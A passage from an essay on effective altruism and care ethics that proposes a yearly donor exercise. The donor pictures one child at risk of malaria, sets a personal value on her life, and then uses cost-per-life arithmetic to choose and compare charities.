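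*The Alienation Objection* describes a way to do this within utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise overall wellbeing. A utilitarian can care directly about each person and use "the greater good" to mean all those separate concerns together, rather than something that competes with them. Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Care Ethics*, likewise argues that effective altruism is largely compatible with care ethics, though some of effective altruism's most vocal critics come from that tradition. A disagreement over money remains. Someone who thinks the person in front of them deserves help whatever it costs will sometimes spend $40,000 on that person. If malaria medicine saves a life for $4,000, about nine more people will die than if the money had gone there.

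### A practice for one life at $4,000

Donors who take the middle position could rely on feeling for one life and arithmetic for the rest. Suppose a donor earns $60,000 and has pledged a tenth of it.

1. The donor pictures one child whom a malaria programme might reach, such as a three-year-old in Nigeria with a high fever, and the mother who sits up with her. They think about what her death would take from her and from her family.
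2. They ask what they would give up to save her if nobody else could. It may help to ask what a stranger should give up to save one of their own friends. Suppose they settle on $20,000.
3. They stop picturing her and do the sums. At $4,000 per life, $6,000 prevents 1.5 deaths on average, which by their own valuation is worth $30,000.
4. They compare programmes with the same child in mind. At $5,500 per life, $6,000 would prevent about 1.1 deaths. Through a charity one hundredth as effective as the malaria programme, it would prevent 0.015.

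The second step keeps the donor from confusing the cost of saving a life with the value of that life, and the fourth keeps the donor from choosing a charity because its photograph is more appealing. The donor doesn't need to feel anything about 1.5 deaths, or about the difference between 1.5 and 1.1, to follow the practice.

Imagining a child shows the donor what is at stake, but it could still mislead them about what their gift achieved. The imagined child is always one who would otherwise have died, but $6,000 pays for about 860 children to take the medicine, and nearly all of them would have lived anyway. There is also about a 22% chance that the gift prevents no deaths.

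The $20,000 is also as unreliable as Daniel's $3 per bird, and a richer donor would offer more for the same child. Someone who would honestly offer $2,000 would conclude that $4,000 was too much to pay, though the child would be no less valuable. Donors would be safer treating their figure as a minimum, and distrusting it if it is below the $4,000 price.

A donor who lets the arithmetic decide how much to give, as well as where, could end up giving away most of their income. If saving a life is worth $20,000 to them and costs $4,000, each dollar given does five dollars' worth of good, so they should keep giving until losing one more dollar would hurt them as much as losing five would now. Economists often assume that a dollar matters twice as much to someone living on half the money. If so, the donor would stop only when they were living on roughly a fifth of their income. Few people will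 do this, and the pledge doesn't require it because it sets the amount separately.

Nobody seems to have tested the practice as a whole. In experiments, imagining a victim's feelings raised concern only slightly, and unit asking, which also starts with one person, increased offers without making people more sensitive to the size of the group. In this practice, donors have to account for the group's size by doing the multiplication themselves. Given the risk of burnout, it probably makes more sense to do the exercise once a year, when setting up a regular donation, than to picture the child before every purchase.
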